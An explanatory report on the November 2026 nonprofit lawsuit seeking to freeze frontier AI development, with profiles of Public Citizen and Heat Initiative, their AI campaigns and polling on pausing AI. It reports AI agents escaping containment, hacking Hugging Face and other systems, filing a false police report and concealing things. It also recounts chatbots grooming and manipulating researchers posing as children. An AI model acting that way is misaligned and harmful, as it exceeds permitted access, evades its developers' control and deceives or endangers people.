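# The four nonprofits suing to freeze frontier AI development: Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Irreplaceable Education Fund

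## What is the lawsuit, and who are the parties?

*Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. v. Anthropic PBC et al.* is a civil lawsuit that four US nonprofits filed on 12 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court, a California state trial court. The plaintiffs are asking for an injunction, a court order that would stop five companies from developing or deploying new frontier AI models. Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. The plaintiffs are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a general business statute that lets private parties sue to stop unlawful or unfair business practices.

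The plaintiffs filed the suit days after Democrats won back control of Congress in the midterm elections. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, first reported the suit for the Associated Press and noted that Congress had not yet regulated AI and that President Trump had encouraged the companies to police themselves. With no federal AI statute to enforce, the plaintiffs are asking a state judge to apply a California law written for ordinary commerce.

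### The parties

The title page of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* gives the plaintiffs' legal names: Irreplaceable Education Fund; Public Citizen, Inc.; Heat Initiative, Inc.; and Future Tech Insights Inc., which does business as the Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, leads their legal team.

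Most US advocacy groups like these fall into two categories, named after paragraphs of the tax code. A 501(c)(3) is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but it may do only limited lobbying and may not back or oppose candidates for office. A 501(c)(4) may lobby freely and do some election work, but its donors get no deduction. Many campaigns run one of each. Either kind can sue a company, because suing doesn't count as lobbying.

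Both kinds normally file a Form 990 each year with the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency. The form is public and shows income, spending and the pay of top staff, but usually not the names of donors. A group has four and a half months after its financial year ends to file, and a routine extension adds six more, so an organisation that began work in mid-2026 will normally have nothing on file until 2027.

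On the other side are five companies, sued as seven legal entities:

| Company | Entities named as defendants | Best-known AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | Claude |
| Google | Google LLC | Gemini |
| Meta | Meta Platforms, Inc. | Meta AI |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group PBC; OpenAI Foundation | ChatGPT |
| SpaceX | SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC; SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. | Grok |

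"PBC" stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter states a public purpose. OpenAI appears twice because a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) explains that some news reports shorten the SpaceX entities to "SpaceXSI".

### The incidents and the warnings

The plaintiffs begin with a series of incidents from July to October 2026 involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf instead of only answering questions. In July, the plaintiffs write, hundreds of agents got out of supposedly protected environments inside OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked the platform of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI found out days later. OpenAI acknowledged the incident and Hugging Face published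 its own findings, according to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentator's analysis of the 63-page complaint. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, also investigated parts of the incident.

After that, the plaintiffs say, news reports had several of the companies investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of other cases in which models acted without human intervention. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs name four of them:

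- an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library
- unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database
- a false report to the Philadelphia police
- getting around a paywall to reach the State of Georgia's vote count data

These incidents differ considerably in seriousness. According to the news stories the plaintiffs cite, all of them involved models from OpenAI (the library and the healthcare database) or Anthropic (the police report and the vote data). The opening paragraphs' case against Google, Meta and SpaceX rests on statements by those companies' leaders and researchers. That difference could matter later because a judge needs grounds for an order against each defendant separately.

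The statements make up much of the complaint's introduction. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, last year put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25% (and, as Swenson adds, the chance that it goes well at 75%). Elon Musk of SpaceX has spoken of "civilization destruction". A Google DeepMind paper described possible harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made the mildest statement, referring to "safety concerns" and the need to keep control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. The most recent statement is from the week of the suit, when Anthropic warned in papers for its planned share sale that harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be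 too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

The plaintiffs use these remarks to argue that the companies know what they are risking. The remarks are fairly strong evidence of that, but much weaker evidence that any particular model is dangerous. Altman made his more than a decade ago, seven years before ChatGPT, and companies selling shares have a legal incentive to list every disaster they can think of.

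### The legal claim

The UCL prohibits business acts that are "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent". A business practice that breaks another law is "unlawful" under the UCL, and a private plaintiff can then sue over it. A practice can be "unfair" without breaking any other law, though California courts have not settled on one test for unfairness. According to Hetzscholdt, the plaintiffs allege both "unlawful" and "unfair" practices.

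Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned report on a small news site, lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems
- developing superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the plaintiffs define as AI that meets or exceeds human intelligence in most or all cognitive domains
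- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack into other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The lawsuit relies largely on public nuisance, an old doctrine that covers conduct harmful to the community at large, such as fouling a river. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes the accusation as one of harm to public health and enjoyment, based on both past incidents and future harm. Swenson adds interference with the use of property such as computer systems. Both descriptions match California's Civil Code, which defines a nuisance to include anything that is injurious to health or obstructs the free use of property.

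The hacking claim looks like the easiest of the five to fit into existing law. State and federal statutes already prohibit breaking into someone else's computer, and there are identifiable victims. But those statutes generally require a knowing or intentional act, and a developer whose agents broke out of a test can say it didn't intend that. Intent is less of an obstacle for plaintiffs under nuisance law. The claims about self-improvement and superintelligence are harder because no California statute forbids building either one, and the worst of the feared harm has not happened. The UCL allows an injunction against someone who only proposes to engage in an unlawful practice, so the claim can proceed even though the harm is in the future, but the plaintiffs still have to persuade a judge that the research itself is a nuisance or unfair.

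Hetzscholdt similarly finds the evidence of safety and control problems substantial but the case for this particular injunction "considerably more difficult". One of his objections is that the plaintiffs treat incomplete understanding of a system as an inability to control it. He argues that nobody can predict with complete certainty how aircraft or medicines will behave either, and that society permits them because people can assess and manage the risks. The plaintiffs would presumably respond by pointing to the July incident, in which OpenAI's containment failed and the company took days to notice.

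### The order the plaintiffs want

EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes a request in two parts. The first would bar each defendant from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one it had on the day of filing, 12 November 2026. The second would bar the defendants from using AI systems to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones. Hetzscholdt gives the same two parts and the same cut-off date.

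This is narrower than some coverage suggests. Claims Journal, for instance, refers to an order barring further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Under the terms EconoTimes reports, the companies could keep selling their existing models, and could presumably repair them or release cheaper ones, as long as none exceeded the capability limit. That limit would be hard to apply, because a model can be better than its predecessor at mathematics but worse at something else, and a judge would need a way to decide whether that makes it "more capable". It is also unclear whether a company's "most capable system" includes models it had built but not released by 12 November. An injunction also binds only the parties, so AI developers outside the suit, including Chinese ones, could continue. Trump's main argument against regulation has been competition with China, and the defendants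 could easily make the same argument.

Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* (2026) says the freeze would last until safety guardrails and public accountability are in place. EconoTimes mentions no such condition. The difference may matter little in practice, because a California court can modify or lift an injunction when the facts or the law change.

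The plaintiffs do not ask for damages, which the UCL does not provide. A private party that wins under it can get an injunction and the return of money or property it has lost, but only public prosecutors can seek civil penalties. To sue, a private plaintiff must itself have lost money or property, and the four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from the companies' models.

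### Other lawsuits over AI development

Florida asked a court to restrain AI development before the four groups did. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and of harming children, including by giving information to school shooters and guidance on self-harm. Florida has also invoked public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. In September, the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reported. That request was still pending when the nonprofits sued.

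On 18 September, a group of chatbot users sued four of the five companies that the nonprofits are suing (all but Meta). Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes their antitrust claim that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers. The two suits do not strictly conflict, because a company that slows down under a court order has not made an agreement with its competitors. A court-ordered freeze might even be legally safer for the companies than a voluntary joint one.

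In October eight states sued OpenAI in courts across the country, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, some of them teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The states want financial penalties. They also want an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, Claims Journal reports.

That last demand is close to the second part of the order the nonprofits are seeking, but it is conditional, as is Florida's. According to EconoTimes, the nonprofits' request has no conditions. Their suit also names five companies, while the state cases name only OpenAI, and the nonprofits are private groups without a state's power to enforce its own laws.

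### The companies' responses and the state of the case

Meta declined to comment on the day of filing, and the other four companies did not immediately respond to Reuters or the Associated Press. Earlier statements and commitments suggest how some of them might respond. After Florida's September request, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had paused training its strongest models and would resume only with more safeguards in place. He also said OpenAI wanted policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company", an objection it cannot easily raise here because the suit names five companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which EconoTimes describes as asking companies to commission outside safety checks and track risks during training and deployment. The defendants could cite the accord, but the plaintiffs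 could cite it just as easily because it has no mandatory timeline or penalties.

The case had only just begun in mid-November. The complaint that Platkin's firm posted online has a blank where the case number should be, and Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no response from any defendant as of 13 November. Four days later, *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026) was still reporting the filing itself. No judge's name, motion or attempt to move the case to federal court had come to light by then, and it is unclear what has happened on the docket since. Silence into early December would not be surprising, because a defendant in a California court generally has 30 days after being formally served with the complaint to respond or to move the case to federal court. Even a company served on the first day would have until about 12 December.

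## What is Public Citizen, and how did it come to work on AI?

Public Citizen is a consumer advocacy group based in Washington, D.C., and by far the oldest of the four plaintiffs. Ralph Nader, a lawyer who had made his name attacking the safety record of American carmakers, founded it in 1971. He wanted consumers to have full-time lawyers, researchers and lobbyists in the capital, as companies already did. The group says it has more than 500,000 members and supporters in *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections*, one of its statements on AI policy.

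Public Citizen recently added AI to its long list of causes. Its website, where it announced the lawsuit in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), divides its work into eight areas, including drug safety, climate, trade and the protection of democracy. AI comes under consumer and worker safeguards rather than having its own area.

### Lawsuits, structure and leaders

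Nader and the lawyer Alan Morrison set up the Public Citizen Litigation Group in 1972. In one of its best-known cases, *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), Morrison represented consumers challenging a state ban on advertising prescription drug prices. The Supreme Court struck down the ban and held that the First Amendment protects purely commercial advertising. Companies have since used that precedent to fight regulation, which Public Citizen usually supports.

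In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Morrison represented Jagdish Chadha, a former foreign student. An immigration judge had let Chadha stay in the country, but the House of Representatives voted to reverse that decision. The Supreme Court ruled that one house of Congress can't overturn an executive decision on its own, which undermined provisions allowing such votes in roughly 200 laws.

In both cases, Public Citizen's lawyers used a few clients' complaints to change a rule for everyone. The AI suit is at least as ambitious, but this time Public Citizen is itself a plaintiff, the defendants are companies, and an outside lawyer, Platkin, leads the team.

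Much of the group's work happens outside court. In May 2026, news broke that Trump's Justice Department was planning a $1.776 billion fund for people it regarded as victims of politically motivated legal action. Public Citizen attacked the plan immediately, and the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, backtracked. In its newsletter, Public Citizen (2026) credits a public backlash for the change. The group was only one part of that backlash, so it's hard to say how much difference it made.

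Public Citizen is legally two organisations. Public Citizen, Inc., the plaintiff, is a 501(c)(4). The Public Citizen Foundation, a 501(c)(3), supports research, public education and litigation. They share a name and staff. News stories rarely distinguish between them, but a court might have to when it considers which one suffered the loss that the UCL requires.

Robert Weissman became president of Public Citizen in 2009 and is now co-president with Lisa Gilbert. J.B. Branch is its usual spokesman on AI. Ortutay and O'Brien (2025) described him as a tech policy advocate in *OpenAI accused of 'consistent and dangerous pattern' rushing product to market*. By August 2026 he was director of federal AI governance and technology policy, which suggests AI had become a bigger part of the organisation's work.

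### First reports and the campaign on deepfakes

Public Citizen published an early major report on AI, *Sorry in Advance!*, in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its researchers Rick Claypool and Cheyenne Hunt warned that generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, could harm democracy, consumers, equality, workers and the environment. They wanted strong government safeguards in place before companies spread the technology widely, and wrote, "Until then, we need a pause." Common Dreams put that demand in its headline, *Experts Demand 'Pause' on Spread of Artificial Intelligence Until Regulations Imposed*.

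So Public Citizen was using the word "pause" more than three years before it sued. But Claypool and Hunt were mainly concerned with the release of products. A better-known open letter that spring, which more than 26,000 people had signed by the time of the report, asked for a six-month halt to *training* any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. Claypool and Hunt also concentrated on harms they thought were already happening rather than on "frightening threats that may materialize." They did allow for governments to block a technology altogether if it proved unsafe. In September 2023, Public Citizen (2023) followed up with a report on AI systems designed to seem human.

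The group's first big campaign for new AI rules concerned deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. In 2023 it petitioned the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, to apply an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation to deepfakes in campaign advertising. In September 2024 the commission declined to write a new rule but said the existing ban applies whatever technology a campaign uses. The group also called on presidential candidates and parties to pledge not to use deceptive deepfakes, according to Common Dreams.

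It had more success in the states, where it promoted and tracked bills on election deepfakes. By 2025 more than half the states had passed such laws. Public Citizen has also said it helped pass "first-in-the-nation" deepfake protections for children. It can claim only part of the credit, because other groups lobbied for many of the same measures and the idea was popular. In an August 2024 YouGov poll, 87% of voters wanted political ads to disclose the use of generative AI.

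The group has had much less success in Congress. In May 2024 it and four other organisations asked the Senate for broad AI legislation, including transparency requirements and measures against election misinformation (Public Citizen, *Five Leading Consumer, Workers' Rights and Tech Groups Call for Comprehensive Guardrails*). Congress has passed no such law.

### Grok, OpenAI and chatbots

In the second half of 2025, Public Citizen began to target particular companies, including two that it would later sue. On 28 August, it announced that a coalition was urging the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to block federal agencies from adopting Grok. OMB is the White House office that sets rules for how agencies buy and use AI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, developed Grok at the time and is now part of SpaceX.

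The General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, made an agreement for Grok anyway. Public Citizen criticised the deal in September, and in October a second letter asked OMB to suspend federal use of Grok because of its inaccuracy and bias. By early 2026 the Pentagon was using Grok too. More than 30 organisations and AI experts then signed a third letter, announced in Public Citizen's *New Letter Warns Next Grok 'Mistake' Could Be Leaked National Security Files*. They wanted OMB to suspend Grok across the government, investigate how it had been approved and require all safety tests to be disclosed. They also asked whether anyone had checked Grok against Trump's own executive order requiring federal AI to be truthful and neutral.

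The letters don't seem to have slowed the government down. At the time of the first letter, Grok was a product that agencies might adopt, and by the third, according to Branch, it had access to classified documents.

Public Citizen also opposed OpenAI's plan to change its corporate structure. In September 2025 OpenAI proposed to give its controlling nonprofit a stake worth about $100 billion in a new for-profit company. On 12 September Public Citizen wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, asking them to reject the plan. They had authority over the change because OpenAI operates in California and is incorporated in Delaware.

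A consumer group might object to a charity receiving $100 billion because a charity whose wealth depends on a company's value has a financial reason not to restrain that company. Bonta and Jennings let a revised deal go ahead in October 2025, after OpenAI accepted conditions on safety and governance. The two OpenAI entities in the lawsuit took their present form in that restructuring.

In November 2025 Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI withdraw its AI video generator, Sora 2, from public use. Branch made the demand in a letter to the company and Altman, which he also sent to Congress. He accused OpenAI of "reckless disregard" for product safety, for people's rights to their own likeness and for democracy. He told Ortutay and O'Brien that he worried most about politics, because people tend to remember the first video they see even if it is fake. He also said women were being harassed with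 fetish videos that got past OpenAI's ban on nudity.

OpenAI didn't immediately respond. It had already tightened its rules after complaints from Martin Luther King Jr.'s family, the actor Bryan Cranston and an actors' union, and Branch complained that this was "all well and good if you're famous". The letter was closer to the lawsuit than anything the group had previously sent OpenAI, because it asked the company to take a product off the market. But OpenAI could have withdrawn that one product and continued to build more capable models.

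Chatbots were the other main subject of this period. In October 2025 Public Citizen published a model state law to protect children from manipulative chatbots. In January 2026 it released *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report on AI "companions" that imitate friends or romantic partners. In *Big Tech's Reckless Release of AI Companion Products Sacrifices Safety for Profit* (2026), the group accused companies of putting millions of people at risk of emotional and physical harm, and noted that more than half of teenagers reported using such products regularly. By April it had counted 25 states considering chatbot laws (Hanson, 2026, *Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws*).

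### The fight over state AI laws

Public Citizen has spent much of its time since mid-2025 fighting preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws. The group's work in the states would have been worth little if Congress had taken away their power to regulate AI.

The first big threat was a proposal in Trump's budget bill to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Public Citizen helped coordinate a campaign in which more than 60,000 people urged the Senate to reject it, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal in July 2025. The result had many causes, including opposition from Republican state officials, but it was the clearest win of any AI campaign the group has joined.

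Supporters of preemption tried again in November, through the annual defence bill and a planned executive order. Within a few days, Public Citizen responded with several publications, including a first version of its memo on opinion polls and a report that put Big Tech's political spending at $1.1 billion. Congress left preemption out of the defence bill, but Trump signed the order in December. According to The Tech Oversight Project, another advocacy group, he used it to threaten states that regulate AI with the loss of federal broadband money.

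In March 2026 the White House proposed a national AI policy that would preempt state laws. Weissman said that, with a narrow exception, it would "effectively mean no U.S. regulation of AI at all" (MLex, *'Disgraceful' Trump AI policy proposal would preempt state laws, Public Citizen says*). In a May report on AI regulation, Public Citizen (2026) pointed out that Trump had himself signed an order on trustworthy AI in government during his first term. A bipartisan preemption bill followed in the House, and more than 130 groups opposed it in a June letter (Demand Progress, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, 2026).

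Throughout this fight, Public Citizen defended the right to make rules for AI. In *Enabling 21st Century AI*, Branch (2025) told a House committee in December 2025 that leadership in innovation requires civil rights protections, safeguards for workers and consumers, and democratic governance. The policies Public Citizen wanted from the government included stronger antitrust enforcement, energy oversight of data centres and human control of autonomous weapons. Those demands assume that companies will keep developing AI and that the government should control how they do it.

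### From asking for rules to asking for a halt

This was still the group's position after the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies published a letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for widespread AI-enabled cyberattacks. They asked governments to spend more on defending hospitals, water systems and other critical infrastructure. Branch replied the same day in Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*. He called the companies hypocrites for asking for government help with dangers they had helped create while lobbying against regulation. If the threat was that serious, he said, it justified "binding rules, independent oversight, and accountability" for the companies. He did not ask them to stop building more capable models.

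In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, including some in which the models concealed things. In response, Public Citizen's *Big Tech's Recklessness Warrants Civil and Criminal Investigation* called for law enforcement, a harsher demand than oversight. But prosecutors can investigate a company without stopping it from training its next model.

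By the time of the lawsuit, Public Citizen's website featured an article titled "Huge Majorities Want AI Stopped Immediately". In the suit, the group asked for a halt to the development of more capable systems. In the passage of the complaint that Swenson quotes, the plaintiffs object that no other industry is allowed to treat developing unsafe products, "much less ones that could kill us all", as inevitable. Claypool and Hunt had also rejected the idea of inevitability in 2023, but they were writing about scams, biased systems and lost jobs.

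The change therefore seems to have come in the autumn of 2026, at least in statements that Public Citizen made on its own behalf. (It also signed a joint statement, the Pro-Human AI Declaration.) Until then, the group had mostly sought limits on products and their uses, and had mostly campaigned about harms that people were already experiencing. Now it also wanted limits on research and development, and it was warning of human extinction. The 2023 call for a pause and the demand that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2 make the shift less abrupt than it might look. But unlike the order the group now wants, neither would have prevented a company from building a stronger model in private.

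### Do "huge majorities" want AI stopped?

Public Citizen has relied heavily on opinion polls to argue that it speaks for the public. In April 2026 it collected about two dozen of them in a memo, *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*. The polls are good evidence that Americans want AI regulated. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 97% of adults agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, and 80% wanted the government to keep such rules even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Large majorities of parents wanted legal safeguards for children who use chatbots.

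The group often overstates this evidence. In the memo's introduction, it claims that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". But Gallup reported in its own summary of the 2025 survey that Americans favour US advancement in developing AI as well as safety rules. The web version, *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It*, presents the same polls under a milder introduction about distrust and support for regulation, which fits them better. The group's press release, *Americans Want an Aggressive Crackdown on AI*, went further than either, saying voters had "unanimously" rejected self-regulation. The closest figure in the memo is 82%, the share of voters in a 2023 poll who didn't trust tech executives to regulate themselves.

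The memo's best evidence for a halt comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In its October 2025 poll, 64% of adults wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe. On a separate question about "expert-level AI", 17% said nobody should ever develop it and another 40% wanted a halt until it was proven safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that the institute organised a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. That is a reason to compare its numbers with other polls, though it doesn't make them wrong.

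Several pollsters asked similar questions in September and October 2026, after the summer's incidents. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected the wording and results of five national polls from that year, including four from those two months. Common Dreams reported another, by the progressive polling firm Data for Progress, on a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The most relevant results are these:

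| Poll | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov, September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Whether AI companies should stop, slow down, keep the current pace of or speed up development | 12% stop; 43% slow down |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Whether companies should stop or slow down "powerful AI systems" until their safety can be evaluated, keep the current pace or move faster | 30% stop; 47% slow down |
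| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence | 68% support; 25% oppose |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, not fast enough or about right | 64% too fast |
| Economist/YouGov, October 2026 | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% too quickly |

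Support for stopping ranges from 12% to 68% in polls from a single month, probably mostly because the questions differed. Data for Progress described one proposal and asked people to support or oppose it, so anyone who wanted AI to slow down had an obvious reason to say yes. CBS News and Quinnipiac also offered "slow down", and more people chose that than "stop". Quinnipiac's "stop" option applied only until companies' systems could be evaluated for safety, which may be why more people chose it than the unconditional option in the CBS poll. The 18-point gap between the two is much larger than their margins of error of 3.5 and 2.5 points. *Half the public wants to pause AI* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that half of adults in another September poll wanted to pause advanced AI.

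The wording also affects how bipartisan the result looks. In the Data for Progress poll, 63% of Republicans supported the bill, while in the CBS poll only 41% wanted companies to stop or slow down.

"Huge majorities" is therefore a fair description of the Americans who think AI is moving too fast, and close to two-thirds support a pause when a pollster offers it as a yes-or-no choice. But the title of Public Citizen's article is about wanting "AI stopped immediately". The CBS question comes closest to that, and about one person in eight chose that answer. Quinnipiac's 30% is a large minority for such a drastic step and would have made a more accurate headline.

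## What is Heat Initiative, and what had it done about AI?

Heat Initiative is a child safety group that campaigns against technology companies. It is about half a century younger than Public Citizen, and it began with one aim: to make Apple look for images of child sexual abuse in iCloud, its online storage service. Sarah Gardner launched the group in 2023 and is its chief executive. (Some biographies call her a co-founder.)

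Gardner had worked for the previous ten years at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to combat child sexual abuse online. She rose to vice president of external affairs and helped write a plan that attracted $63 million to remove abuse images from the internet, according to Tech Policy Press' *Sarah Gardner*.

### The dispute with Apple

In August 2021, while Gardner was at Thorn, Apple announced a system for finding known child abuse images as people uploaded photos to iCloud. The user's phone would compute a digital fingerprint of each photo and compare it with the fingerprints of images that child protection organisations had already identified. Apple would be able to see the matching photos only after an account had about 30 of them, and its staff would check them before making a report. Thorn welcomed the plan as "a significant milestone". Security researchers and civil liberties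 groups objected that the system could search for any image, so a government that controlled the list of fingerprints could use it to look for political material. Apple paused the plan within weeks and abandoned it in December 2022.

Gardner emailed Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, at the end of August 2023, a week before she planned to go public. She asked Apple to detect, report and remove abuse images in iCloud, and to give users a robust way to report them. She argued that Apple's own design had shown that privacy and child safety could coexist, and that detection would protect survivors' right to privacy too.

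Apple (2023) replied the next day in a letter from Erik Neuenschwander, its director of user privacy and child safety. He wrote that Apple had found no practical way to scan people's photos without endangering their security and privacy. He said scanning everyone's files would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit. It would also make bulk surveillance possible, and users could never be sure that nobody had reconfigured the tool to look for something else, such as political activity. He added that scanning on other platforms had led to false accusations against people who had only shared ordinary pictures of their babies.

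The baby pictures are a weak argument against Apple's 2021 plan, because a system that looks for copies of known images will rarely flag a new family photo. That mistake is much more likely when software tries to recognise abuse in new pictures. The worry about surveillance is harder to answer. Apple promised at the time to refuse any government request to add other material to the list, but it might not be able to keep that promise in every country where it sells phones. Gardner's email did not address this problem.

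Neuenschwander did offer to work with child safety groups to make it easier for users to report abuse to the police, which was close to part of what Gardner wanted. He also pointed to Communication Safety, a feature that intervenes when a child receives or tries to send nude images. It works entirely on the phone and Apple never sees the pictures, so it does nothing about abuse images already stored in iCloud.

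On 12 September 2023, as Apple unveiled a new iPhone, Heat Initiative flew a plane over the company's headquarters with the banner "Dear Apple, Detect Child Sexual Abuse in iCloud" (Heat Initiative, 2023). It also took out a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* and sent a mobile billboard around the site. 9to5Mac described a multi-million-dollar campaign, a large sum for a group only months old. The Intercept (2023) was unsympathetic, describing Heat Initiative as a group formed to campaign against some of Apple's strong privacy protections for its customers.

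Apple has not agreed to the campaign's iCloud demand. Gardner repeated it at the company's 2026 developer conference, where she said advocates had come to Apple five times since 2023, according to UltraViolet's *At WWDC, Advocates Demand New CEO John Ternus Stop Enabling the Spread*. A biography of Gardner published by World Without Exploitation credits the campaign with prompting Apple to expand its safety features. The campaign may have prompted later changes, but Neuenschwander's letter, written before the public campaign began, already listed several expansions, including turning on Communication Safety by default for children's accounts.

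Abuse survivors have also sued Apple, arguing that the abandoned system would have found and removed images of them, according to notes on Brapodd for a podcast with Gardner. That lawsuit and Heat Initiative's campaign both faulted a company for failing to deploy a technology, whereas in the 2026 lawsuit Heat Initiative wants companies to stop developing one.

### From abuse images to chatbots

By the spring of 2024, Gardner (2024) was warning in *AI is Supercharging the Child Sex Abuse Crisis. Companies Need to Act* that AI made it possible to generate sexual images of anyone, including children, "with the click of a button". She had worked on the same problem at Thorn, but AI was a new source of the images. At the 2026 protest, she accused Apple of profiting from apps in its store that people can use to undress children in photos.

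In 2025 the group took up a new issue, what chatbots say to children. That April, ParentsTogether Action, an advocacy group for parents, published conversations in which Meta's AI carried on a romance with a researcher posing as a young user. When she worried that her parents would object to the age difference, the chatbot replied that "age is just a number". Heat Initiative, the youth group Design It For Us and sixteen other organisations joined ParentsTogether Action in an open letter. Heat Initiative is now suing Meta and other companies.

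### The Character.AI study

Heat Initiative's most substantial work on AI came in September 2025, when it and ParentsTogether Action published a study of Character.AI. The platform let users create chatbots with custom personalities, often based on celebrities or fictional characters, and publish them for others to talk to. It was open to anyone aged 13 or over. Character.AI is not a defendant in the 2026 lawsuit, but Google had licensed its technology and rehired its two founders in a $2.7 billion deal.

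For ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), adult researchers posed as five invented children aged 12 to 15, each with a detailed background. "Emma", 13, was autistic, depressed and lonely, and "Connor", 15, had a father who had lost his job and a pastor who blamed immigrants. They registered each account as a child's. "Olivia" was 12, too young for the site, so they gave her a 13-year-old's account and had her tell every chatbot she was 12.

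They then chose ten chatbots for each child, 50 in all. Each had to suit the child's interests and have had at least 5,000 interactions. A researcher talked to each one for 15 minutes and mentioned the child's age within the first five minutes. The 26 chatbots that offered ideas of their own, raised topics and asked questions went on to a longer round, with conversations of 30 to 60 minutes. The first round would have taken 12.5 hours, so researchers must have spent roughly three-quarters of the study's 50 hours on those 26.

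The researchers counted 669 harmful interactions, or about one every five minutes. They defined a harmful interaction as a single response containing harmful content, however many sentences long. With advice from Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who studies children's use of media, they sorted the responses into five categories. Their definitions cover a wide range of behaviour:

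| Category | Responses | Serious behaviour included | Milder behaviour included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | Simulated sexual activity; encouraging a child to hide a relationship from parents | Flirting; excessive praise; cuddling |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | Claiming to be human; encouraging lies to parents | Asking for more time together |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | Threats with weapons; support for self-harm | Making alcohol sound cool |
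| Mental health risks | 58 | Recommending changes to medication | Discussing treatment |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | Racist or otherwise hateful language | Failing to challenge a stereotype |

Some of the conversations were alarming. A chatbot playing a 34-year-old art teacher took Olivia into his private office, swore her to secrecy and confessed romantic feelings for her. Another, playing a *Star Wars* character, suggested that Emma stop taking her prescribed antidepressants and explained how to hide the pills from her parents. An "Autism Therapist" chatbot claimed to be a real person with years of training.

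Character.AI's filters blocked some content, including attempts by chatbots to start sexual scenes. They also stopped Emma from describing self-harm and showed her a helpline. But when she used a slang word for self-harm, the chatbot, playing Eeyore, replied "that sounds nice".

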